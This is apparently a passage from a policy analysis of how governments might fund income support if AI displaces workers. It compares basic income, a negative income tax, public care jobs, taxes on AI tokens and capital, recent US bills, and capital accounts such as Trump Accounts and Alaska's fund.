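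A negative income tax is one such rule. The government pays a fixed amount to people with no income and reduces the payment by part of each dollar a person earns. With a basic income, the payment does not fall at all as earnings rise. The table compares the three, using $12,000 as the full payment and ignoring other taxes.

| | Total income without a job | Total income with a $14,000 job | Payment to someone earning $70,000 |
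|---|---|---|---|
| Floor for jobless people only | $12,000 | $14,000 | $0 |
| Negative income tax that withdraws 50 cents per dollar earned | $12,000 | $19,000 | $0 |
| Universal basic income | $12,000 | $26,000 | $12,000 |

Anthropic calls the common floor a "natural on-ramp" to a negative income tax or a basic income. Once everyone without a job gets the same amount, the government can move to either one by letting people keep more of the payment when they work.

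Neither Amodei nor Anthropic suggests an amount for a basic income. At $1,000 a month, with about 270 million adults in the US, it would cost:

270 million × $12,000 = $3.24 trillion a year

That is about 10% of a GDP of roughly $32 trillion, and more than 60% of federal revenue in fiscal year 2025. The payment would still leave someone with no other income below the federal poverty line, which was $15,650 for a single person in 2025.

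The gross cost exaggerates how much money would move from some people to others, since many people would pay for their own basic income through higher taxes. If the government taxed all earnings at an extra rate *t*, the net gain of someone who earned *y* would be:

12,000 − *t* × *y*

With an extra 20% tax on earnings, someone who earned $60,000 would pay $12,000 more, which would cancel out the basic income. People who earned less would gain, and those who earned more would lose. A negative income tax with a 20% withdrawal rate would leave everyone below $60,000 in the same position as the basic income would, but it would look far cheaper in the budget because the government would not pay money out and then collect it back. The tax on work is the harder problem, and it would also raise less money if the labor share fell.

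Very fast growth would make a basic income easier to afford. If GDP were 32% higher, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, the $3.24 trillion cost would be less than 8% of GDP. A targeted transfer of similar size would restore knowledge workers' income to its no-AI level, but a basic income would not, because most of the money would go to the more than six in ten adults who are not knowledge workers. The analyst would get back $12,000 of a $70,000 salary.

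There is still a case for paying everyone. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that inequality could grow greatly even if many well-paid jobs remain, because a larger share of income would go to owners of capital. A benefit only for the unemployed would not address that inequality.

### A trial of $1,000 a month

The best American evidence on payments of this size comes from a trial by OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to fund. Starting in late 2020, it gave 1,000 randomly chosen people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A control group of 2,000 people got $50 a month. Participants lived in Texas or Illinois, were 21 to 40 years old at the start, and had low or moderate household incomes, averaging about $30,000.

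In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Vivalt and colleagues found that people who got $1,000 a month were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labor force than the control group and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Not counting the payments, recipients' own income was about $1,500 a year lower, or roughly 13 cents for each dollar they received. They spent most of the extra time on leisure, and the study found no improvement in the quality of their jobs.

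*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller et al., 2024) found large improvements in stress and food security at first, but these effects on well-being faded quickly. By the second year, the study could rule out even small gains in mental health, although the payments continued. It found no improvement in physical health.

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objects to basic income in *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026). The trial gives limited support to the claim that cash payments create dependence. Recipients worked less, but the great majority of those with jobs kept working. However, the payments had a fixed end date, and people may be more willing to give up a job if they expect the money to last for life.

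Results from poorer countries are more favorable. *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis* (Knight, 2026) summarizes a review of 115 studies of 72 cash programs in low- and middle-income countries. On average, recipients worked more and had better psychological well-being. They likely worked more because a small sum there can buy livestock or goods for a shop, which creates work for the owner, whereas an unemployed American accountant has less use for that kind of investment.

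Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) counts more than 250 guaranteed income pilots in 40 states and the District of Columbia over the past decade. But trials in a normal labor market can't show how a basic income would work after mass displacement. Most participants in OpenResearch's trial could get jobs, so it measured how much less people work when they have a choice. After mass displacement, governments would need to know whether people with no prospect of a job could live on the money for years, and whether losing their careers would harm them even if they could.

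Payments to 270 million adults could also raise rents or change wages, effects that a trial with a thousand people across two states could not show. OpenResearch also did not have to tax anyone to fund the trial. But a fall in people's willingness to work would do less harm if AI had made jobs scarce, because others would want the hours they gave up.

A more useful trial would pay everyone in a town that had just lost its main employer and compare that town with similar ones. It would still miss one part of the problem, because people could move to places with jobs. Anthropic's research fund could pay for such a trial in a small town. A $30 million grant would give about 800 people $12,000 a year for three years.

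### Plans that don't depend on a forecast

Governments have to prepare for job displacement without knowing whether it will be mild or severe, temporary or lasting. Two publications from Google DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main competitors, compare policies with this uncertainty in mind. One of them, *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), evaluates eleven policies by their effects on people's welfare, resilience, agency and democratic power, how well they would hold up across different scenarios, and how feasible they are.

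The essay dates from July and is now on the website of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays and debate that Google DeepMind launched in September. According to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), the institute's publications "should not be read as Google's official view".

A separate DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 policies and a range of conditions, from mild disruption to an economy without human labor. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy based on a negative income tax, which targeted industrial policy would support. The recommendation comes from an automated evaluation by multiple agents. This method can apply the same criteria to many policies, but its results aren't evidence of how workers or voters would react.

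A negative income tax is still a sensible choice. Payments would rise as people's earnings fell, whether or not they had lost their jobs, and would shrink if wages recovered. That would help if pay collapsed while unemployment stayed low, as in one version of Anthropic's extreme scenario. The government also wouldn't have to decide whether a shock was temporary or whether AI had caused it. The main difficulty is that tax authorities usually learn people's income once a year, while someone who loses a job needs money within weeks. A negative income tax would therefore work better alongside unemployment insurance than as a replacement for it.

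In November, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank that studies inequality, published *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, which similarly argues that uncertainty about the speed or size of AI's effects is no excuse for failing to enact policies that can help workers now. Monroe (2026) had argued earlier, in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, that sweeping job displacement would require more than unemployment insurance.

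The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. Officials would then not have to determine the cause of each layoff. The safety net would also be useful even if severe job losses from AI never came, since people lose jobs in every recession.

### Can income replace work?

Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, argues in *On AI* (2026) that governments should aim for full employment. He objects that Silicon Valley leaders promoted basic income as a way to accept permanently higher joblessness instead of counteracting it, and he criticizes proposals for an "AI dividend" as new versions of the same idea.

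The criticism applies only partly to Amodei, who would provide long-term support only if demand for labor fell permanently. Anthropic also says there is dignity in work and that society should keep looking for ways to maintain full employment. But Sperling is right that a government with a basic income ready might try less hard to preserve or create jobs.

Amodei is optimistic that people can find purpose even if AI is better than they are at everything. He notes that people still devote their lives to chess, Go and mountain climbing, and that others admire them for it, although machines can do all of these better. These examples show that people can value an activity without being the best at it. They are weaker evidence about what most people would do without a job, because chess players and climbers chose their pursuits, while people who lose their jobs don't choose to stop working.

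There is good evidence that work can benefit people in ways that cash does not. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam et al., 2022) describes an experiment with 745 people in refugee camps in Bangladesh. Some got a job, some got the same amount of money without one, and the rest got neither. Employment improved psychological well-being much more than cash alone, and 66% of those with jobs were willing to work for a time without pay. The refugees had few other ways to fill their days, so the effect might be smaller for people with more choices.

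Free time doesn't necessarily lead people to new pursuits. In the early 1930s, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the only large factory had closed. Residents had far more time to read, but they borrowed only about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging. They had also become very poor, so the study can't separate the effects of losing work from the effects of losing money.

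Some of the harm may come from what society expects of people. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, found that long-term unemployed people in Germany became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired. Their daily lives hardly changed, but nobody expected them to have a job anymore. This supports Amodei's hope more than the chess players do. If paid work stopped being the norm for everyone, being without it might hurt less. But norms may change much more slowly than AI, which is a reason to want the extra time Amodei hopes to gain through policy.

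### Paying people to teach and care

Anthropic proposes one policy that would provide both income and work. If disruption reached Tier 3, the government would spend much more on jobs that involve people and communities, particularly in fields such as teaching and health care that are already short of staff. Anthropic argues that this would fill jobs that current budgets have left empty and keep paid work available for people who want it. It acknowledges that the second reason depends on a value judgment not everyone shares, but says the proposal is justified without it.

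A smaller version would start in Tier 2. People receiving basic needs relief would get more money if they took jobs in fields short of workers, including child and elder care, infrastructure, public safety and ecosystem restoration. This could save money, but it would tempt local governments to replace regular care workers with people on relief. Paying the normal wage for the job would remove that temptation.

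A program in Marienthal later tested this approach. From 2020, it offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least a year. Kasy and Lehner, in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*, compared people who started earlier with people who started later, and the town with similar towns. Participants had better economic security, more social contact and a stronger sense that others valued them, though their physical health did not improve. Long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply. Participation was voluntary, which probably helped. The program employed only dozens of people, so it's uncertain whether a national government could find useful work for millions.

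Public jobs would cost less than a basic income because they would go only to people who wanted them. At $60,000 each, including wages and overheads, 6 million jobs would cost $360 billion a year, or about 1.1% of GDP. That is roughly a ninth of the cost of paying every adult $1,000 a month, and each worker would get far more than $12,000 a year.

Many displaced office workers would need training before they could teach or nurse, and some would be bad at these jobs. Patients gain little from a carer who took the job only because they couldn't find office work. The government would therefore have to select people as carefully as other employers do, so some would be turned down and would still need income without work.

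## Taxes on AI companies, AI use and capital gains

Supporting millions of people without jobs would require a lasting source of money. In the essay, Amodei suggests taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, which people pay on the profit from selling assets such as shares. Anthropic's Framework also lists taxes on consumption and levies on AI use, measured by tokens, computing power or revenue. It also includes "digital dividends", payments to the public funded by taxes on the digital sector.

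Anthropic sees borrowing as a normal way to pay for income support in a sudden slump, but it wants new taxes if the economy keeps growing and the lost jobs don't return. Neither document gives a rate for any tax, and Amodei doesn't say which companies would be taxed. The only rate he has suggested is the "perhaps 3%" of revenue in his May 2025 token tax idea.

In January 2026, Amodei argued in "The Adolescence of Technology" that extreme inequality would morally justify heavier taxes. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that the tax could be general or aimed at AI companies' profits. Amodei also warned billionaires that if they didn't support a good version of such a tax, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob", which will persuade only those who expect to lose a political fight over taxes.

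### Would growth create the tax base?

Amodei writes that fast growth "should create the tax base for shared prosperity". Whether it does depends on who receives the new income, because the US taxes wages more heavily than income from capital. Suppose the government takes 25% of labor income and 15% of capital income:

| | Output | Labor share | Tax on labor | Tax on capital | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
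| Starting point | 100 | 60% | 15.0 | 6.0 | 21.0 |
| Labor share falls, no growth | 100 | 45% | 11.3 | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Labor share falls, output grows by half | 150 | 45% | 16.9 | 12.4 | 29.3 |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030 | 132.4 | 45.2% | 15.0 | 10.9 | 25.8 |

If the labor share falls to 45%, output has to grow by 7.7% to keep revenue at 21. Very fast growth would easily exceed that, so Amodei is right that revenue would rise. Anthropic is also right in the Framework that the government would collect a shrinking share of output as the economy grows.

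But the government would also have to spend more. In the extreme scenario, revenue is 4.8 higher than without AI, but restoring knowledge workers to their no-AI income would cost about 9% of GDP, or 11.9. If the government taxed capital at the same 25% rate as labor, revenue would be 33.1, an increase of 12.1 and just enough to pay for the transfer. That assumes the higher tax wouldn't reduce investment. Growth would therefore create enough income to fund the transfer, but Congress would have to pass the tax increase.

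With less growth, there might be no extra revenue. In the variant of the extreme scenario where GDP is only 7.2% higher, if the labor share fell just as far, revenue would be 20.9, slightly less than without AI.

Iselin and Nunn, in an analysis excerpted by TaxProf Blog (2026), apply the current tax system to several possible AI futures. With rapid AI growth, federal revenue in 2030 could be up to $216 billion (3.3%) higher than the Congressional Budget Office projects. The gain would be about twice as large if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares of income. The $216 billion would cover about 60% of the cost of 6 million public jobs at $60,000 each.

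The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors rapid adoption of technology, considers fears about the tax base exaggerated. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) estimates that tax revenue would shrink only if the labor share fell from 57% to 52% within one year. Over ten years, the share would have to fall to about 21%. These estimates are a good answer to predictions that revenue will collapse, but they don't show that revenue would grow as fast as the need for income support.

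### What to tax first, and what later

About three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor, through payroll taxes and most of the income tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out what could replace it if AI reduced the economy's need for human work. They first calculate the most that a tax on labor could raise, as a share of output:

*s* / (1 + *εs*)

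Here *s* is the labor share, and *ε* measures how strongly people cut their hours when their take-home pay falls. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum revenue is 46% of output with a labor share of 60%, 37% with a labor share of 45%, and less than 10% with a labor share of 10%. Current labor taxes raise much less than the maximum, so the formula doesn't imply a crisis soon. But if labor earned very little of the economy's income, no tax rate on wages could fund the government.

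Korinek and Lockwood divide the transition into two stages. In the first, a smaller share of the economy's income comes from work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. They argue that the government should rely mainly on consumption taxes at this stage, which people pay when they spend money, whether it came from wages or wealth.

An investor who has $1 million in AI shares and no job pays no tax on wages. Under a 25% consumption tax, the $1 million buys only $800,000 worth of goods. If the shares grow by 10% a year, the investor can still buy 10% more by waiting a year, so the tax doesn't discourage saving. A 25% tax on the return would reduce the reward for waiting to 7.5%.

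In the second stage, AI systems run companies themselves and reinvest most of the proceeds in assets such as data centers and power plants. Little of this income would be paid to people as wages or spent on consumption, so consumption taxes would raise little from it. The government would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to a harvest, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which is about 4%.

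Of the levies that Anthropic lists, a tax on tokens would suit the first stage if it applied only to consumers, while a tax on computing power would mostly have to wait until the second. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, compare taxing computing power now to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

They make an exception for rents, meaning profits above what it takes to attract an investment. If a company would have built a data center for an 8% return but earns 30% because it has no serious competitors, the government can tax the extra 22 points without deterring construction. In practice, it's hard to tell how much of a profit is rent, because an investor in ten AI start-ups may need a huge return on one to make up for losing everything on the others.

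The case for leaving ordinary returns on capital untaxed also depends on how high consumption taxes can go. If there is a limit, it is best to tax capital too in Korinek and Lockwood's model. Such a limit could be a serious problem in the US, which is the only one of the 38 OECD countries without a national value-added tax, the usual way of taxing consumption. A consumption tax would have to be about 37.5% to replace all current US taxes.

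Consumption taxes take a larger share of income from poor people, who spend most of what they earn, but the overall effect depends on how the government uses the money. With a 10% tax, someone who spends $30,000 a year pays $3,000, and someone who spends $300,000 pays $30,000. If the government gives each of them $5,000, the first gains $2,000 and the second loses $25,000.

### How much a token tax would raise

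If AI companies had revenue of $100 billion a year, a 3% tax would raise $3 billion, or about $11 per US adult. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (2026), Adam Michel of the libertarian Cato Institute cites an optimistic projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending in 2027. A 3% tax on all of it would raise $42 billion, or about $156 per adult. That is less than the $54 billion a year it would cost to give 3 million people $1,500 a month. The tax would probably raise much less, since AI spending includes chips and buildings as well as payments for using models.

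Amodei told Axios that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as fast as he expects. A 3% tax would raise $1 trillion a year only if AI companies had annual revenue of about $33 trillion, slightly more than the US economy now produces in a year. The tax could raise trillions over many years, but at that rate it could not pay for a large basic income unless AI companies came to dominate a much bigger economy.

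A higher token tax would raise more revenue, but the economic loss would grow faster than the revenue. The loss from a tax tends to grow with the square of its rate, so raising the rate from 3% to 9% would at most triple the revenue while making the loss about nine times as large.

### Who would pay, and how they could avoid it

The company that pays a token tax to the government doesn't necessarily bear its cost. If competition has already pushed AI companies' prices close to their costs, the companies will have to pass most of the tax on to customers. If a company has few competitors and large profits, its shareholders may bear more of the tax.

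| Tax | Who would probably bear it | How they could avoid it | Effect on investment and AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher capital gains tax | People who sell assets at a profit | Keeping the assets or donating them | Could discourage investment, but doesn't make AI more expensive to use |
| Extra tax on AI companies' profits | Mainly shareholders | Moving profits to low-tax countries | Small if it applies only to rents |
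| Broad consumption tax | Everyone who spends, including the wealthy | Buying abroad or off the books | Little effect on either |
| Levy on tokens or AI revenue | Customers, and shareholders where competition is weak | Running a free model on one's own computers | Stops uses of AI that are barely worth their cost |
| Tax on computing power | Owners of data centers, then their customers | Building data centers abroad | Less investment in data centers and more expensive AI |
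| Tax on automating jobs | Firms that automate, and their customers | Starting a company that never hires people for those jobs | Slows job losses but also prevents some useful automation |

A capital gains tax applies only when someone sells. A founder with $10 billion in shares can keep them and borrow against them to pay for a house, and under current law heirs owe no tax on gains from before the founder's death. A higher rate would give owners more reason not to sell, so it would raise less than the size of AI fortunes suggests. Taxing gains at death would recover much of the lost revenue. Revenue would still be volatile, because people realize fewer gains when share prices fall, possibly just as unemployment is rising.

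Kahn reports that Anthropic's founders have committed to giving away 80% of their wealth. If they donated shares directly to charity, neither they nor the charity would normally owe capital gains tax on those shares.

A company can move its profits more easily than its customers. An AI company could transfer ownership of its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, then pay that subsidiary to use it. This is one reason Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, favor a token tax, which countries could collect wherever people use AI. The tax would also raise money for countries without leading AI companies.

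Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies, which run the models on their computers, check the token counts that AI companies report. If an outside check failed, the government could tax the company based on average use, and then inspect its systems if necessary. But Google and Microsoft both run clouds and sell their own AI, so they would partly be checking themselves. Someone who downloads a free model and runs it at home doesn't buy tokens, and Irwin and colleagues treat such models as an unsolved problem. A high tax on tokens would encourage large firms to run free models themselves.

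A token tax could be a fixed amount per token or a percentage of the price. Suppose a million tokens cost $10 and the tax is $1. If the price falls to $1, a fixed tax doubles the customer's cost, while a 10% tax falls to 10 cents. A percentage is safer because it adjusts to prices, but it raises less money as AI gets cheaper, unless people use much more of it. Under a fixed tax, two customers could also pay different amounts for identical work, because different models and languages need different numbers of tokens for the same text.

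A tax on AI revenue would not require counting tokens, but officials would have to decide which revenue comes from AI. If a company adds an AI assistant to its $30-a-month office software without changing the price, it could argue that the assistant brings in no revenue.

### The case against taxing automation

ITIF argues that a tax on tokens, computing power or automation would punish firms for becoming more productive. Large technology companies could afford the tax, but it would be harder for small businesses, which often have the most to gain from the technology. ITIF compares such taxes to taxing tractors during the agricultural revolution. Michel adds that workers need better tools to earn more, so taxing the tools could hold down wages. He also considers the tax base too small, since even a 100% tax on $1.4 trillion of AI spending would raise less than half the cost of paying every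 US adult $1,000 a month.

A 3% tax would do little damage to useful adoption. It would raise the cost of the $50,000 AI system in the earlier example to $51,500, still less than the worker's $52,000, so the firm would buy the system anyway. For the same reason, it would save few jobs. The objection is stronger against a rate high enough to save many jobs.

ITIF's comparison with tractors also leaves out that the tax system already favors machines. Employers pay payroll taxes on wages but not on software. If they borrow to buy AI equipment and deduct both the interest and the full cost, the tax on the investment can become negative, which amounts to a subsidy. Removing that subsidy would be a sensible first step, and it would not require officials to define AI. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that Bill Gates called for taxes on AI tokens and robots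 in an August interview because the current system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines".

Korinek and Lockwood reply with Korinek and Stiglitz's argument for steering technology, which is that a tax on AI that replaces workers would encourage companies to develop AI that helps workers instead. This argument weakens once human work has lost most of its value, so a tax on automation is most useful as an early, temporary measure and is a poor way to fund permanent income support.

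### Anthropic's interest in the design

Anthropic writes in the Framework that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but doesn't say how much that is. In October 2025, it wrote that taxes on tokens and computing power "deserve serious study", even though they would reduce its revenue and profit. After lawmakers introduced bills, Osmonbekov asked Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 whether they supported the proposed taxes, and neither responded.

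The design of a tax on AI companies would make a big difference to Anthropic. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI don't make a profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A higher tax on profits would cost Anthropic nothing until it made a profit, while a 3% tax on revenue would cost it money immediately. A company with $10 billion in revenue and $12 billion in costs would owe $300 million on top of its $2 billion loss. Google could pay such a tax out of its advertising profits, so a revenue tax might strengthen the largest companies.

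Anthropic would do much better under the token tax that Korinek and Lockwood prefer than under the one Amodei proposed in 2025. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt AI that businesses use in production, and Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. Amodei's proposal included no such exemption. The exemption is economically sound because it prevents taxes from accumulating as one business sells to another. But it would also spare firms that replace their own staff with AI, unless a consumption tax applied to the products they sell.

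Korinek was an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council when he and Lockwood published their work, and he has since joined the company. They disclosed his membership and said Anthropic had no input. Their argument for sparing business investment follows a well-known 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, so there is no need to suspect they wrote it to suit Anthropic. Their proposal is still convenient for AI companies, because the taxes most likely to slow the companies' growth come last.

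### The pledge on electricity prices

Data centers use so much power that they can raise electricity prices for everyone nearby. Amodei writes that AI companies should pay for these increases, and that Anthropic has already pledged to do so. He thinks the public's hostility to data centers is largely a way of expressing wider economic fears about AI.

Someone would have to estimate what prices would have been without the data center. Suppose a region uses 100 million megawatt-hours a year, and the price rises by $3 per megawatt-hour. Customers pay $300 million more a year, but part of the increase may come from the cost of gas, a cold winter or other companies' data centers. If Anthropic caused a third of the increase, the company would owe $100 million. Anthropic also rents computing capacity from other companies, which makes its share harder to determine.

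The pledge deals with a real cost and doesn't require a new law. But it is voluntary, covers one company and only protects people from higher bills. It would not provide money for displaced workers, whereas a tax on data centers' electricity could.

### Tax proposals in Congress and the states

Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee, all Democrats, have introduced the bill closest to Amodei's token tax. Major AI companies would owe 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliated companies, whichever is more. Both rates would rise with unemployment once it passed 5%. The money would fund new jobs in areas such as construction, child care and elder care.

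Taking the larger amount makes it harder for a company to avoid the tax by undervaluing its tokens. Linking the tax rate to unemployment is riskier. In an ordinary recession, AI companies would pay a higher rate as their sales fell, even if AI had not caused the job losses. And if displaced workers stopped looking for jobs, the tax rate might not rise when it should.

In September, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed taxes on technology companies to pay for an "AI Horizon Fund" that would respond to job losses, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, notes that Kelly's bill defines a unit of computational processing as 10 kilobytes of data. That is about 1,700 words of plain English text, while a 3-megabyte photo would be 300 units. The amount of data is a poor indicator of how much work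 an AI has done or whether it has replaced anyone.

Other Democrats would tax the infrastructure behind AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a tax on the energy that data centers use, along with a wealth tax and a corporate minimum tax. Senator Ron Wyden would change how the government taxes data centers and add a new levy, with some of the money going to displaced workers. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, would take a 50% stake in leading AI companies through a one-time tax.

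Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reported in June that Republicans are divided over taxing AI. Senator Mike Rounds argued that a tax would slow AI development in the US and move it elsewhere, while Senator Josh Hawley called the push for taxes "not bad". Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, have instead proposed a tax credit for employers, worth 30% of what they spend on training workers in AI, up to $2,500 per employee each year.

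Some of OpenAI's proposals go as far as the Democrats'. In April, OpenAI proposed taxes on AI-driven returns and automated labor, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026).

States can tax AI too, but many have instead been exempting data centers from sales taxes or reducing their property taxes to attract them. Ending those tax breaks would be simpler than creating a new tax, though a state that acted alone might lose projects to its neighbors. Mallory McMorrow, a Democratic state senator in Michigan, has called for a token tax on commercial uses of AI to fund apprenticeships. Ramzanali's list of options for local, state and federal governments also includes a tax on robotaxis and a surcharge on firms that displace workers.

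Ramzanali cites polls that suggest such taxes are popular. In one from October, 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In another, 69% of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI. The second poll came from Working Families Power, a progressive group, and its question linked the tax to help for workers. Support might be lower if people expected to pay more for the AI they use.

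None of these federal taxes appears to have become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will control them from January 2027. This matters more for taxes than for most AI policy because nearly all the sponsors are Democrats, and Wyden is the party's senior member on the Senate committee that writes tax law. The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills, but they will be able to get hearings and votes that a Republican majority could have denied them.

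Passing a tax on AI will still be difficult. Senate rules let some budget bills pass with a simple majority, but President Trump could veto them until 2029. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, which would require many Republican votes.

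## Capital accounts and public shares in AI companies

Taxes on AI would collect money after the gains appear, and Congress would then have to decide who gets it. A government could instead give people shares or other assets beforehand, so that they own part of the gains. Anthropic calls capital accounts that do this "pre-distributive".

Capital accounts and public shares are appealing because the same change that lowers someone's wages could also raise the value of what they own. But it takes a lot of wealth to make up for a fairly small loss of pay. In Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, knowledge workers earn 11.5% less than they would without AI, while capital income is 81% higher. An analyst on $70,000 would lose about $8,000 a year. To make that up, the analyst would need roughly $200,000 in investments, which at a 5% return would have earned about $10,000 a year without AI. The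 amount needed is probably higher, because part of the extra capital income goes to people who make new investments.

Amodei discusses universal capital accounts in only one sentence of the essay. Anthropic would start expanding existing accounts in Tier 1 and lists a "dramatically expanded" version among its Tier 3 options.

### The federal accounts for children

Congress created the existing accounts, called Trump Accounts, in 2025, and they opened in July 2026. Any child under 18 with a Social Security number can have one, and US citizens born from 2025 through 2028 can also get $1,000 from the Treasury. That money goes into low-cost funds that track the US stock market (Primack 2026, *Trump Accounts are catching on, but slowly*). Families, employers and charities can add more.

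By October, the Treasury had automatically opened accounts for over 60 million children, bringing the total to nearly 70 million. But a child doesn't get the $1,000 until a parent claims the account through an app or website, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts* (2026). Most parents haven't done so. Primack suggests this is because many haven't heard of the accounts, claiming one requires many steps and sensitive information, and Trump's name puts some people off.

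About 1.7 million children had received the $1,000, or one in four of those eligible, according to a Wall Street Journal estimate reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026). The computer entrepreneur Michael Dell and his wife Susan have pledged $6.25 billion to give $250 each to 25 million children born too early for the government's deposit. In late November, Dell said over 90% of that money was still unclaimed.

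Newsroom America's *Friends and Family Contributions to Individual Trump Accounts Top $1 Billion* (2026) gives the Treasury's more favorable total of over $9 billion in deposits, including more than $1 billion from relatives and friends. This total probably includes money that no child has received yet, because the government's deposits for 1.7 million children, the $1 billion from relatives and friends, and the Dells' entire pledge add up to $8.95 billion. Without the unclaimed part of the Dells' pledge, the sum would be about $3.3 billion.

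Take-up may improve soon. Parents claimed nearly a million accounts over the Thanksgiving weekend, and Primack expects most major tax filing services to offer the option in the coming tax season. The accounts are permanent, but the $1,000 deposits will end after 2028 unless Congress renews them.

### What Anthropic would change

Anthropic wants to extend the accounts first to young adults entering the workforce and to workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and eventually to everyone of working age. To start with exposed workers, the government would have to find out who works in those occupations. Covering everyone born in certain years would be simpler, and the government could deposit the money without waiting for people to claim it. Many people miss out on the children's accounts because they have to act first.

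Anthropic would also let people withdraw money for retraining, professional credentials, moving and other costs of changing jobs. Under the 2025 law, children generally can't withdraw anything before the year they turn 18. After that, the account works much like a traditional retirement account, with income tax on most withdrawals and usually a 10% penalty before age 59½. The penalty has an exception for college costs but not for job-related moves.

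The third change would let people hold shares in AI companies. In June, Anthropic objected that the accounts could hold only index funds and not a stake in AI companies. A fund that tracks the US stock market already held shares in companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, but not in companies that had yet to sell shares to the public, including Anthropic.

Much of this gap has since closed. In September, the Treasury issued temporary rules that let the accounts receive donated shares (Lin, *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*, 2026). By 20 November, Anthropic had raised about $93.5 billion in its stock market listing (EconoTimes, *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation*, 2026), so index funds can buy its shares once the indexes they track include the company.

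### How much an account would be worth

The table shows how a single deposit could grow if investments return 7% a year. It uses a median wage of $50,000, close to the Labor Department's figure for 2024. The last column assumes wages rise by 3% a year, so the account has to replace a larger salary later.

| Years until the money is needed | $1,000 grows to | Deposit that would replace $50,000 | Deposit needed if wages rise |
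|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 5 | $1,400 | $35,600 | $41,300 |
| 10 | $1,970 | $25,400 | $34,200 |
| 18 | $3,380 | $14,800 | $25,200 |

The workers Anthropic wants to cover early may need the money soonest, so their deposits would have the least time to grow. Depositing $35,600 for each of the roughly 270 million US adults would cost $9.6 trillion, about 30% of GDP, and each deposit would grow enough in five years to replace one year's median wage. Anthropic says that accounts can't make up for job loss that comes soon, so governments must pair them with income support.

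Living on the returns would take far more money. If an account can pay out 4% a year indefinitely, it needs $300,000 to provide $12,000 a year, the amount of the basic income discussed earlier. The $3,380 that a newborn's deposit might reach after 18 years would pay about $135 a year.

Very fast growth would help, but not enough. At 20% a year, $1,000 would become about $2,500 in five years and $26,600 in eighteen. An economic boom doesn't guarantee such returns, because share prices already reflect the growth investors expect. Someone who buys shares in an AI company today earns an unusually high return only if the company does better than investors now expect.

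Paying for a career change is a more realistic goal. Sectoral training like WorkAdvance costs about $4,500 to $7,500 extra per person. A deposit of $3,200 to $5,300 would grow to that amount in five years, while a $1,000 deposit would cover less than a third of even the cheaper program. Training grants would still be cheaper for the government, because they go only to people who take a course. But people can use an account for whatever is holding them back, such as the cost of moving.

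### Alaska's fund

In Tier 3, Anthropic also lists sovereign wealth funds, which are government-owned investment funds. The best-known American example is the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state has put at least a quarter of its royalties from oil and other minerals into the fund since the 1970s, and the fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982.

The fund holds more than $80 billion for about 740,000 residents, or over $100,000 each. Yet over the past decade the dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000, partly because the state also uses the fund's earnings to pay for public services. In 2016, the governor cut the dividend by about half during a budget crisis. The federal government would also be tempted to cut payments from a national fund, especially if it had to make them when tax revenue was falling.

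Politicians can take money from an individual account less easily than from a public fund, but the account's owner can use it up. An analyst who spends the whole account on retraining at 30 has nothing left if AI takes over the new occupation ten years later. Alaskans can't sell their share of the state's fund, so the fund can pay them for life and also pay children who aren't born yet.

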